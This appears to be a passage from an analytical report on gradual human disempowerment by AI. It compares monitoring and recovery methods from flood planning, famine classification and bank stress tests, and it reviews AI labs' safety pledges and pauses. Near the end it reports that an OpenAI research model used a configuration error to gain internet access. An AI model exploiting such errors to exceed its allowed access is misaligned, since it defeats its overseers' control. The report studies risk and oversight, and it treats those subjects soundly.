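An analyst could treat the agency's fallback staff in the same way. Suppose AI system outages longer than *d* days occur with a frequency proportional to exp(−d/2). At first the staff can decide claims by hand for ten days before families miss their rent, and longer outages happen once in a hundred years. As experienced caseworkers leave, that limit falls to four days. Outages too long for the staff to cover become exp(6/2), or about 20, times as frequent, although the AI system is as reliable as before. The analyst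 could use the new frequency in an ordinary event tree.

Hunter expects sea-level rise to appear mainly as more frequent extremes, so a count of floods captures most of the harm, though a marsh can also turn salty without a storm. A count of outages would miss more of the harm from gradual disempowerment, because in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could lose their influence without any outage.

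### When hunger becomes a famine

Hunger also worsens by degrees, but aid agencies need to know when to call it a famine. They use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a scale with five phases. An area is in Famine, the worst phase, when it meets three conditions set out in Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025):

- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
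- At least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

The conditions for Famine are a convention, and nothing physical changes when the death rate passes two per 10,000 people a day. In a district of 500,000 people, that rate means 100 deaths a day. At a rate of 1.5, 75 people would die each day, or 2,250 in a month, and the district would not be in Famine however many of its children were malnourished. The classification partly allows for this by rating households separately, so a family can be in Catastrophe, the equivalent phase for households, while its district is not yet in Famine. Phase 4, the phase below Famine, is also meant to prompt action, and the World Food Programme (WFP) describes it as the "final warning for action".

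A convention like this lets people compare places and keeps governments from inventing their own definitions, but it also has to suit the place where it is used. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports on a study in *The Lancet* which argues that mass starvation can go unclassified for long periods because deaths reach the threshold late. L. H. Lumey of Columbia University, one of the researchers, says the mortality thresholds were developed for rural Africa, not for middle-income cities.

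The classification was the basis for declaring famine in Somalia in 2011 and South Sudan in 2017, according to PEER's *New international guidelines for food security and malnutrition analysis*. In Somalia, forecasters had warned of drought since late 2010, but large-scale aid arrived only after the declaration in July 2011. In *Slow onset disasters*, Jiménez Alonso observes that a slow hazard gives people time to prepare but may not seem urgent enough for them to use it.

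An auditor could use a similar convention to define dependence on AI. For example, an agency could count as dependent if it reviews fewer than a fifth of its decisions, failed its last drill without the AI system and has left families without money during an outage. The last condition would make the definition harder to dispute, but it would delay the finding until people had been hurt, as the death rate does for famine. An auditor who wanted a warning would drop that condition, but would then have to persuade managers to act on a failed drill that had harmed nobody.

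### Plans that wait for a signal

Dutch water planners can't wait for agreement on how far the sea will rise, and don't want to pay now for defences that may prove unnecessary. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to postpone part of the decision. For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet its objective, such as a safety standard for dikes. The paper calls this point an adaptation tipping point. Unlike a tipping point in a feedback model, it means only that the measure is no longer adequate.

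The planners then estimate when the measure would reach that point in many possible futures, which gives the measure a rough "sell-by date". An estimate such as "in about 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60" is precise enough. A diagram like a metro map shows which measures could follow.

In one illustrative map, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and measure B would meet them for only about five more. Measures A and D would meet the targets for the rest of the century in every climate scenario, and measure C would do so in all but one. A planner could choose C and watch for signs of that scenario. The indicators to watch are called signposts, and the value at which someone has to act is called a trigger.

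Planners can follow this procedure without assigning a probability to any scenario. They do need to know how long each measure takes to carry out, because they subtract that time from the sell-by date to find the last safe moment to decide. The agency that needed two years to train caseworkers had to make the same calculation.

London's flood defences follow a plan of this type, Thames Estuary 2100. Climate London (2021) published several of the plan's thresholds. One is an average of 50 closures a year of the Thames Barrier, the row of steel gates that keeps storm surges out of the city. Another is a one-in-a-thousand-year water level at the barrier of more than 6.5 metres above the national reference height. Engineers have to complete the next improvements before the estuary reaches these thresholds.

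As the sea rises each year, operators close the Thames Barrier more often and have less time to maintain it. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* that higher river walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open on more high tides. The benefits agency has a similar problem when claims multiply and nobody has time to retrain its reviewers. The equivalent of higher walls would be to make some errors harmless, for example by paying a disputed claim until a person has decided the appeal.

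The plan has already changed in response to evidence. Its 2023 update brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier from 2050 to 2040 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). Officials have since told the *Financial Times* that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070, because operators have used the gates more than expected and the structure is wearing out faster. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes) adds that the government may have to decide almost immediately. If a replacement took 20 years, a decision in 2040 would produce a new barrier in 2060, at the end of that range.

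### Choosing what to watch

The Dutch government asked a group of ten experts to watch for signs that its delta plan needed to change. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) sets five tests for a signpost. A signpost should be measurable, give a signal in time, seldom give a false one, convince the people who have to act, and connect to an institution that can act.

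These tests conflict. Politicians care most about flood damage, but severe floods are so rare that a trend in damage takes a very long time to detect. An indicator nearer the cause, such as a river's average flow, shows a trend sooner but worries people less. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring several indicators at once.

They also tested how soon a signal would appear. In simulations of a future with 4°C of warming by 2100, half of the runs showed a statistically significant trend in the yearly peak rainfall shortage by about 2025 to 2035. For average summer river flow, half did so by about 2035 to 2045. By the usual standard, a trend is significant if there is at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing it when nothing has changed. They suggest planners could accept a chance of up to 25 per cent when starting to prepare, and keep the 5 per cent standard for expensive construction.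 If a measure takes decades to build and being late would be disastrous, planners may have to start without any signal.

For the benefits agency, this favours measures of everyday work, such as the share of drafts that reviewers change, over counts of disasters, such as weeks in which thousands of families go unpaid. The former are closer to river flow and the latter to floods. An unexplained fall in the share of changed drafts could justify a drill, which takes few resources. Rehiring a hundred caseworkers would need stronger evidence, unless training them took so long that the agency could not wait for that evidence.

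### Storylines without probabilities

Climate researchers also use storylines, which follow a plausible course of events in detail without estimating how likely it is. A storyline starts from a condition, such as a particular storm arriving after another half-metre of sea-level rise, and traces what would fail and why. Planners can use it to examine a combination of circumstances that has never occurred and so has no recorded frequency.

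In their guidance on the IPCC's definition of risk, Reisinger and colleagues do not require report authors to quantify uncertainty, and expect that for most one-off events they will be unable to. Authors should then describe how large the harm would be, whom it would affect, whether people could reverse it, and how well researchers understand how it could happen. If they call a risk "high", they have to explain what that means, for example that at least a stated number of people would face water shortages. Kaplan and Garrick would object that a planner who chooses between two sea walls is relying on a probability anyway and should write it down.

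A storyline for the agency might begin in 2032, when the supplier of its AI system withdraws the product at three months' notice. The agency has twenty caseworkers who can still decide claims, but the neighbouring agency, which uses the same supplier, wants to hire them. The rules have changed twice since the last training manual was written. The analyst can work out how long families would wait for money and which earlier decision would have shortened the wait most. This is useful even if the analyst does not know how likely the withdrawal is.

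Plausibility alone, however, is a low standard. Reisinger and colleagues point out that leaving the house could always end badly, but that people would not normally call it a risk they need to manage. An analyst can write many storylines about AI, and a minister with money for only one remedy cannot use the method to decide which of them to prepare for.

### From sea level to human influence

Hunter could estimate λ because tide gauges had recorded sea level at 198 sites for at least 30 years each. He could also draw on the physics of how a warming ocean expands and melting land ice adds to it, and he cites a physical upper limit of two metres for the rise this century. Even so, he could not choose between a projection centred on 0.54 m and one centred on 1 m. Analysts of gradual disempowerment have no agreed measure of human influence, and no theory that puts an upper limit on how fast people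 could lose it.

Measuring human influence could change how people behave, whereas a tide gauge does not affect the tide. If people had to decide at least half of the agency's appeals, managers could meet the target by having staff sign the AI system's decisions a few seconds after opening them. The recorded share would stay at 50 per cent even though the staff no longer had any real influence.

Famine is a closer precedent for gradual disempowerment than sea-level rise is, because people's decisions help cause famine and can also obstruct the surveys that would reveal it. The current edition of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification uses "Famine Likely" for areas where analysts think a famine is probable but can't collect enough evidence to declare one. A regulator could similarly class an agency that refused to hold drills or release its records as probably dependent on its AI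 system, so that the agency would gain nothing by withholding them.

The people who monitor a hazard must also remain able to respond to it. A rising Thames doesn't make the Environment Agency worse at reading gauges or ordering new flood gates. But if the benefits agency's managers let an AI system summarise the monitoring data and recommend a response, their own ability to respond could decline along with the skills they are supposed to be monitoring. A regulator outside the agency could decide when action is needed instead, as long as its own staff still read some of the files.

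How often indicators need reviewing also depends on how fast the hazard moves. The Thames plan's managers have reviewed its indicators about every five years, beginning with the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), and that interval suits a hazard that moves by millimetres a year. At the benefits agency, if people's share of appeals fell from 100 per cent by 8 points a year, it would be 60 per cent at the first five-year review. If the agency then began training new caseworkers, which takes two years, the share would fall to 44 per cent by the time they finished.

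## How financial stress tests assess risks that build up slowly

Bank supervisors also deal with a hazard that can grow for years before it does much harm. Households, firms and governments take on more debt, lenders become less careful, and nobody knows whether or when a crisis will come. Supervisors often leave that question open and calculate how the banks would fare if a severe crisis began now. They repeat the calculation, so the results can show that the banks have gradually weakened even if nothing dramatic has happened between tests.

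### Why sound banks can form a fragile system

Ordinary bank supervisors check whether each bank could survive its own losses. Macroprudential policy deals with the financial system as a whole, because a step that protects one bank can weaken all of them if they all take it at the same time.

Suppose ten banks each hold assets of £100 billion, financed by £95 billion of debt and £5 billion of the owners' capital, and each wants to keep its capital at 5 per cent of its assets. Each then loses £1 billion, which cuts its capital to about 4 per cent. A bank can get back to 5 per cent by selling £19 billion of assets and repaying debt. If only one bank does this, it will probably succeed. If all ten do, they put £190 billion of assets on the market, and the price of everything they hold might fall by 2 per cent. Each bank then loses almost £2 billion more, so by following a prudent rule it ends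 up with capital of only 2.6 per cent of its remaining assets.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warns of such fire sales, which can also make it harder for households and companies to borrow. Non-banks can be the sellers too. According to the 2026 report, hedge funds that were reducing their debts helped to push up the French government's borrowing costs that year.

Risk also tends to build up while it looks low. Suppose a bank lends buyers 90 per cent of a house's value, so a buyer borrows £180,000 against a house worth £200,000. If prices rise by a fifth, the house is worth £240,000 and the loan looks safe, at 75 per cent of the house's value. The bank now lends the next buyer £216,000 against an identical house. If prices then fall back to where they started, the second loan is larger than the value of the house. Few borrowers default during the boom, because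 anyone in difficulty can sell at a profit, so an analyst who estimates default rates from those years will find the least risk when the newest loans are the most dangerous. Delegation to AI could hide risk in a similar way, since an office with a reliable AI system never has to find out whether its staff could cope without it.

### A stress test step by step

The US Federal Reserve tests the country's large banks every year against a scenario it writes. The 2026 scenario was a recession in which GDP shrinks by 4.6 per cent, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent, according to the Fed's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). The scenario is meant to be worse than anyone expects, and the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is. The Fed designs its scenarios to be harsher when the economy is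 strong. For example, unemployment also peaked at 10 per cent in the 2025 scenario, but it rose further because it started lower.

The Federal Reserve then estimates what each bank would lose over nine quarters. Its *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts the total for 32 banks at 708 billion dollars, including 203 billion on credit cards. The banks would earn about 719 billion after running costs, which would roughly cover the losses.

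Next, the Fed works out how much capital would be left. Its main measure is the CET1 ratio, which compares a bank's most reliable capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, with its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The ratio for the 32 banks together falls from 12.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent in the fourth quarter and recovers to 12.7 per cent by the end. The legal minimum is 4.5 per cent. Results vary widely between banks. First Citizens' ratio, for example, falls from 11.2 to 6.7 per cent.

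The 1.6-point fall was the smallest since 2020, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test*, even though the Fed projected greater loan losses than the year before. The banks' loans had grown by about 10 per cent in 2025. The Fed also projected more interest income, partly because its models predict higher income in a crisis for banks with strong recent income. Lending growth had raised that recent income, so a lending boom can improve a bank's result even though the test is meant to reveal the dangers of such booms.

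In the last step, the Fed normally remedies weaknesses by using the results to decide how much extra capital each bank must hold. But in February 2026 its board voted to keep the existing requirements until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models, so the 2026 results changed no bank's requirement. The Bank of England's 2025 test simulated a recession with unemployment at 8.5 per cent and interest rates at 8 per cent. The British banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5 to 11 per cent, and no bank had to strengthen its capital after this test either, as Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reports.

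### Adding the reactions of other firms

This kind of test covers each bank's losses but not the harm that the ten banks in the example did to each other by selling. The Bank of England developed its system-wide exploratory scenario to study such reactions. It gives banks, insurers and investment funds the same scenario, asks each what it would do, and then works out how their actions would combine. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, each plan looked reasonable on its own, but some funds planned to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them.

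The second exercise examines private markets, where companies raise money outside the stock exchange and public bond markets. In its scenario, a global recession reduces the flow of credit and spreads losses among asset managers, investors and banks. The scenario also includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank of England expects to finish the exercise in 2027.

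Public offices could make the same mistake as the funds. Suppose five offices use AI systems from one supplier, and each plans to borrow twenty caseworkers from the others if its system fails. If the supplier's service goes down, all five need help at once and none can give it. A separate test of each office might find all five plans adequate.

### A gauge for the build-up of debt

A stress test measures how well banks could absorb a crisis, but supervisors also want to know whether the danger is growing. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended that supervisors watch the credit-to-GDP gap. They add up what households and non-financial companies owe, divide the total by GDP, and subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. If debts come to 150 per cent of GDP and the trend is 144 per cent, the gap is 6 percentage points.

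The gap serves as a guide to the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The guide sets the buffer at zero until the gap reaches 2 points, and at 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets once it reaches 10. For a gap *g* between those limits:

buffer = 2.5 × (g − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore calls for a buffer of 1.25 per cent. Supervisors can depart from the guide, and the Bank of England relies heavily on judgement. It cut the British buffer from 1 per cent to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), it kept the rate at 2 per cent despite greater global risks because banks were well capitalised and showed no sign of restricting loans to protect their capital. Takvim's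 *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026) reports that the rate was still 2 per cent in November.

The main evidence for the gap comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. They compared many indicators across many countries and found that the gap was one of the best single predictors of a banking crisis, often signalling one several years ahead.

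Most of the evidence against it concerns the trend. Supervisors have to estimate the trend without knowing what comes next, and two economists at the Federal Reserve, Edge and Meisenzahl, found that later data could change the American gap by as much as the gap itself. A long boom also raises the trend. If the trend has reached 165 per cent of GDP and debts then fall back to 150 per cent, a new boom would have to add 17 points before the guide's recommended buffer rose above zero. The gap can also rise when GDP falls. If GDP shrinks by 5 per cent, debts of 150 per cent of GDP become 158 per cent without any new lending. With a trend of 144 per cent, the recommended buffer would then be at its maximum in the middle of a recession.

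The trend would be an even bigger problem in a measure of delegation to AI. Suppose an agency compared the share of claims its AI system decides with the average for the previous five years. If the share rose by 8 points every year, the gap would settle at 24 points, whether the system decided 40 per cent of claims or 90. The gap can reveal unusually fast delegation, but an agency worried about steady delegation has to track the share itself.

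### Proposals to stress-test AI

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. It wanted firms to prepare for market shocks that automated systems might trigger (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI (Claims Journal, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, 2026). The committee found that neither authority ran AI-specific stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026), and accused both of waiting to see what happened.

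In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that accusation but agreed that stress tests would be useful. She said the Bank was writing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, adding AI to its tests of cyber-attacks and operational failures, and working with other countries to simulate AI trading agents. The simulations are meant to show when such agents would all buy or sell together, like the ten banks, and whether changing their objectives would prevent it. Breeden thought that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly.

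The plans have since become more definite. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms withstand and recover from cyber-attacks and other disruption. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. An industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise on handling several AI-related incidents at once. As of October, the Bank was also considering AI as one option for the next system-wide exploratory scenario but had not yet decided.

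The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has focused on how firms manage AI. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on twelve "sound practices", one of which covers cyber risk (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). Good practices might make an AI failure less likely, but a list of them doesn't measure how well a firm would cope with one.

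Most of these exercises start from a shock, such as an attack, an outage or a fall in share prices. Breeden's economic scenarios come closest to describing a slow process, because they include different paths of AI adoption. None of these projects is designed to measure people's influence over society. They are more useful for their methods, especially the tests of recovery.

Bailey, the Bank's governor, says its policy on operational resilience is "already predicated on the assumption of disruption". A bank has to show that it could restore an important service after a severe but plausible failure, however good its defences are. The Bank is considering whether some services also need a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service while the main system is down. The same reasoning applies to human oversight. In June 2026 Breeden said that having a person check every action by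 an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). If people can't check every action, it matters more whether they could take over the work again.

### An office without its AI system

Recoverability means whether, how fast and at what cost people could resume a function that AI systems perform. Suppose a benefits office has to decide 1,000 cases a day. It used to employ 100 caseworkers, who each decided ten a day. An AI system now decides nearly all the cases, and 40 caseworkers remain. In the scenario, the system is unavailable for two weeks.

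The office switches the system off for a day and gives the staff a normal mixture of cases. The 40 caseworkers decide eight cases each, which is 80 per cent of the old rate, for a total of 320. In a second test two years later, the remaining 25 caseworkers work at 60 per cent of the old rate and decide 150. The office's ordinary performance report shows 1,000 decisions a day on both dates.

Like a bank, the office needs a standard for judging these results. Suppose 200 of each day's cases are urgent because the families will run out of money if they have to wait. Suppose also that the office can train ten new caseworkers a quarter, and that everyone returns to the old rate with practice.

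| | First test | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 40 | 25 |
| Cases each decides in a day | 8 | 6 |
| Cases decided in a day without AI | 320 | 150 |
| Urgent cases left undecided each day | 0 | 50 |
| Time to rebuild a staff of 100 | 18 months | Almost two years |

The office passes the first test but fails the second. No identifiable event marked the day it lost the ability to deal with every urgent case, but the managers don't need to find that day. They also learn more from the tests than from counting staff. The number of caseworkers fell by 37.5 per cent, but the number of cases they could decide fell by 53 per cent because those who remained had also become slower.

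The test can also help managers choose a remedy. If each caseworker decides six cases a day, the office would need 34 caseworkers to decide 200 urgent cases in a day, so it could hire nine more. Or it could give its 25 caseworkers enough practice to get back to eight cases a day each, which would be exactly enough. Practice costs less than nine salaries if it takes up less than 36 per cent of the staff's time, but an office that relied on it would have nobody to spare if one caseworker fell ill.

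A stress test supplies the scenario and the damage for Kaplan and Garrick's table, but not the probability. The office can find out that 50 urgent cases a day would go undecided without knowing whether the system fails once a year or once a century. The result doesn't show how much the office should spend on a remedy, but critics can ask to see the cases, repeat the test or dispute the assumption of a two-week outage.

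Recoverability is only part of what gradual disempowerment threatens. The staff might still be able to decide cases, but nobody might have the authority to switch the system off. The workload could also outgrow the staff's capacity even if they lost no skill. If quick decisions encouraged more people to apply and the office received 2,000 cases a day, the original 100 caseworkers could handle only half of them. For functions that people have never performed, such as checking millions of transactions a second, there is no earlier human rate to compare with.

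### Objections to stress tests

A stress test can give false comfort if the danger lies outside the scenario. In the summer of 2008, Iceland's financial supervisor tested the country's banks for losses on loans, bonds and shares and for a fall in the currency. All of them passed. The three largest collapsed within days of each other that October, chiefly because they could no longer borrow the foreign currency they needed to repay their debts. Irish banks also passed tests before 2008. The authorities had considered a fall in house prices, but not one as large as what followed. Prices fell by about half, and the state had to rescue the banks.

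An office that tested only a two-week outage could make the same mistake. A supplier might withdraw its system for good, or the system might keep working but give subtly wrong answers, so that nobody knew when to take over. Managers could widen the search by starting from the failure. They would assume that families had gone without money for a month and ask what could have caused it, but they would still have to think of the cause.

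Firms also adapt to a test once they know how it works. The Fed's models project losses of 17.1 per cent on credit cards and 1.5 per cent on ordinary American mortgages. A bank that moved 10 billion dollars from cards to mortgages would reduce its projected losses by about 1.6 billion, even if those mortgages were riskier than the model assumed. The Fed has published its models, which helps outsiders find errors but also makes such adjustments easier. The managers of the office could likewise bring back retired staff for the day of the test or choose simple cases. An outside examiner who arrived unannounced and picked the cases at random would make both harder.

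The authorities can change a test as well. British banks' capital ratio fell by 5.2 points in the 2019 test and by 3.5 in the 2025 test, and Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* attributes part of the difference to changes that made the exercise less severe. The Bank of England also judged the results against a lower standard. It had technical reasons, including an accounting rule that would otherwise have raised capital requirements without good cause. But detecting a slow decline requires results that are comparable over time, so the office should repeat one scenario unchanged and add new ones beside it.

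The largest difficulty in applying this approach to a whole society is that no institution can require every organisation to maintain human competence. The Bank of England can raise the countercyclical buffer for all UK banks at once, so no bank loses business to a rival that holds less capital. But if one firm keeps fifty people in practice in case its AI systems fail, it bears the cost alone, and its competitors can hire those people away when the failure comes. Regulators could require recovery tests within their own sectors, as the Bank does for banks, but coverage would be uneven.

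Buffers can come under pressure even where an institution has the power to require them. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that in November 2026 the Bank said global financial risks had intensified and, on the same day, proposed lowering capital requirements for some British banks. The Bank has a reasonable case, since it judges the system to be resilient and expects the change to support lending. The same argument for a cut would apply to a buffer of skilled people every year that the AI systems worked. Such a buffer would also be harder to maintain than capital, which doesn't lose value just because it goes unused. Caseworkers keep their skills only if they regularly decide cases that the AI system could decide faster.

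## Does the erosion pass through datable decisions, and does resistance interrupt it?

The agency that pays housing benefit can lose control of its claims by decision or by drift. A decision is a datable change in who may do what, made by someone with the power to refuse it, as when a manager signs an instruction that ends human review. In drift, practical control changes while the rules stay the same. Caseworkers must still review every draft, but as the number of drafts grows, the time they spend on each falls from eight minutes to forty seconds.

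Event-based models can be used to count losses of control only if those losses happen through decisions. Some failures to act are borderline cases. A manager who sees the number of drafts double but hires no more reviewers has made a choice of a sort, and the yearly budget gives it a date. But if every omission counted as a decision, an analyst could find one on any day. A reasonable test is whether the manager rejected a proposal to hire more reviewers.

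People may also resist. If they do, a curve of steadily rising delegation will be wrong, and so will a fixed sequence of steps.

### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He finds that in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, all the feedback reinforces the risk and people mostly look on. He thinks such passivity is unlikely given how people have responded in the past. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

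Some of the other mechanisms Jedlička describes could speed up disempowerment. One is lock-in, where an early choice becomes too hard to undo. People who work for AI companies or grow attached to AI companions might also form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend further dependence. Institutions differ too, so the European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might take a different course from the United States. He therefore concludes that the process may branch, reverse or jump, which is broader than claiming that resistance will stop it.

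Lock-in is a point in favour of event-based models. In the Gauge Act of 1846, for example, Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over the width of their tracks. An analyst could treat such a decision as a single event with effects that last for generations.

Jumps are harder to represent in a tree. In an office of 100 caseworkers deciding whether to refuse a new AI system, one might refuse alone, a second if one colleague has, a third if two have, and so on, until all 100 refuse. If the second caseworker needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, the refusal stops at one person, although opinion in the office has hardly changed. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action* (2026) reports similar jumps in a model with several rival movements. When too many people are ready to act first, protest splits into small factions, and when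 slightly too few are, it collapses. A government that deters the first activists could therefore inadvertently help a mass movement form.

Jedlička uses the historical cases only as analogies and offers no procedure for building scenarios from his mechanisms. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. His critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth path, but it provides no probability for any other path.

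### Whether resistance keeps its strength

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist, and they doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep each other in check. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit adds that specialists tend to expect some other system to correct the one they study. Those who study the economy count on the state, and those who study the state count on culture.

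Kulveit and colleagues' account of why institutions have served people suggests a further reply, which is that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could halt production in 2023, but a walkout at an office where AI decides 95 per cent of claims might delay only the remaining 5 per cent. Jedlička points out that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations were. If the reply is right, they would have to organise while their employers still need them.

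A simple calculation shows how much the outcome can depend on the strength of resistance. Suppose competition raises the share of work delegated to AI, *D*, by 8 percentage points a year. Resistance lowers *D*, but it requires both grievance, which grows with *D*, and leverage, which depends on the share of work people still do, 1 − *D*. If resistance removes 40 × *D* × (1 − *D*) points a year, it peaks at 10 points when AI does half the work, and delegation that starts from zero stops rising at 28 per cent. If the multiplier is 30 instead of 40, resistance peaks at 7.5 points a year. Delegation then slows almost to a halt near 50 per cent but still reaches 100 per cent after about 68 years, compared with 12.5 years without resistance.

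The figures are invented, but they show why adding some resistance to a model isn't enough. A moderate difference in its strength determines whether delegation stops permanently or is only delayed for a long time. Even with the stronger resistance, a sudden push that took delegation past 72 per cent would leave people with too little leverage to stop the rest.

### A pledge that changed on known dates

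Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, provides the clearest dated case of a safeguard weakening under competition. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. The policy has changed several times since, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces what happened to the promise. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In the second version, of October 2024, it widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

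Anthropic's explanation describes a situation like the race between two firms that would both rather keep human review. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic has to match them. Neither condition covers a close race against one careless rival, where the pressure to cut safeguards would be greatest.

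Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use, and it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it fairly favourably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

An event-based modeller can use this history because each change has a date and a text, and the company's board had the power to refuse it. But two changes to the pause promise in 29 months are very weak evidence of how often such changes happen. If they occurred at random, the true average could be anywhere from one every ten years to three a year.

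The same policy shows that attaching a response to a threshold may not turn a trend into an event. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) admits that these levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. Williams and Freund report that a company also has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if it would then face costly safeguards or a pause.

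### Two companies slow down

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training by at least six weeks to improve security and make the model follow human intentions and values more reliably. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

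OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

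These pauses are evidence of balancing feedback. An analyst who treated the loss of the promise as a step towards unrestrained development would not have predicted the November delay. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause even while the promise stood, but it later paused when no promise required it to. Six weeks is a modest delay, however, and Anthropic had originally promised to wait for as long as the safeguards took.

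Competition also seems to have limited how far Anthropic would go alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of restraint.

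Amodei also describes a balancing force that works through recruitment. When engineers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this works well only if Anthropic stays near the front of the race, and that staying there encourages others to race too. The strategy could therefore strengthen safeguards while also speeding up the development that puts them under pressure.

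### What set off the pauses

OpenAI responded to an incident, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. That makes Anthropic's delay the more interesting case for gradual disempowerment, which may never involve an incident. Anthropic was under pressure, though. Nolan describes a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

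If this pressure contributed to the delay, it is an example of the mobilisation Jedlička describes. The timing alone can't establish that it contributed, because worry about future models may have been enough to cause the delay. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in the course of society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. He reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect AI development, and a six-week delay is far too weak to qualify.

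The pauses also affected how fast AI systems become more capable, while gradual disempowerment depends on how much people delegate to them. A society could therefore repeatedly slow the development of AI and still delegate more to it every year. Neither company gave tasks back to people as part of its pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its repaired defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. One of Anthropic's published goals is likewise to use AI to search its development records for signs of danger. These methods may improve security, but they leave people relying on AI for part of the oversight.

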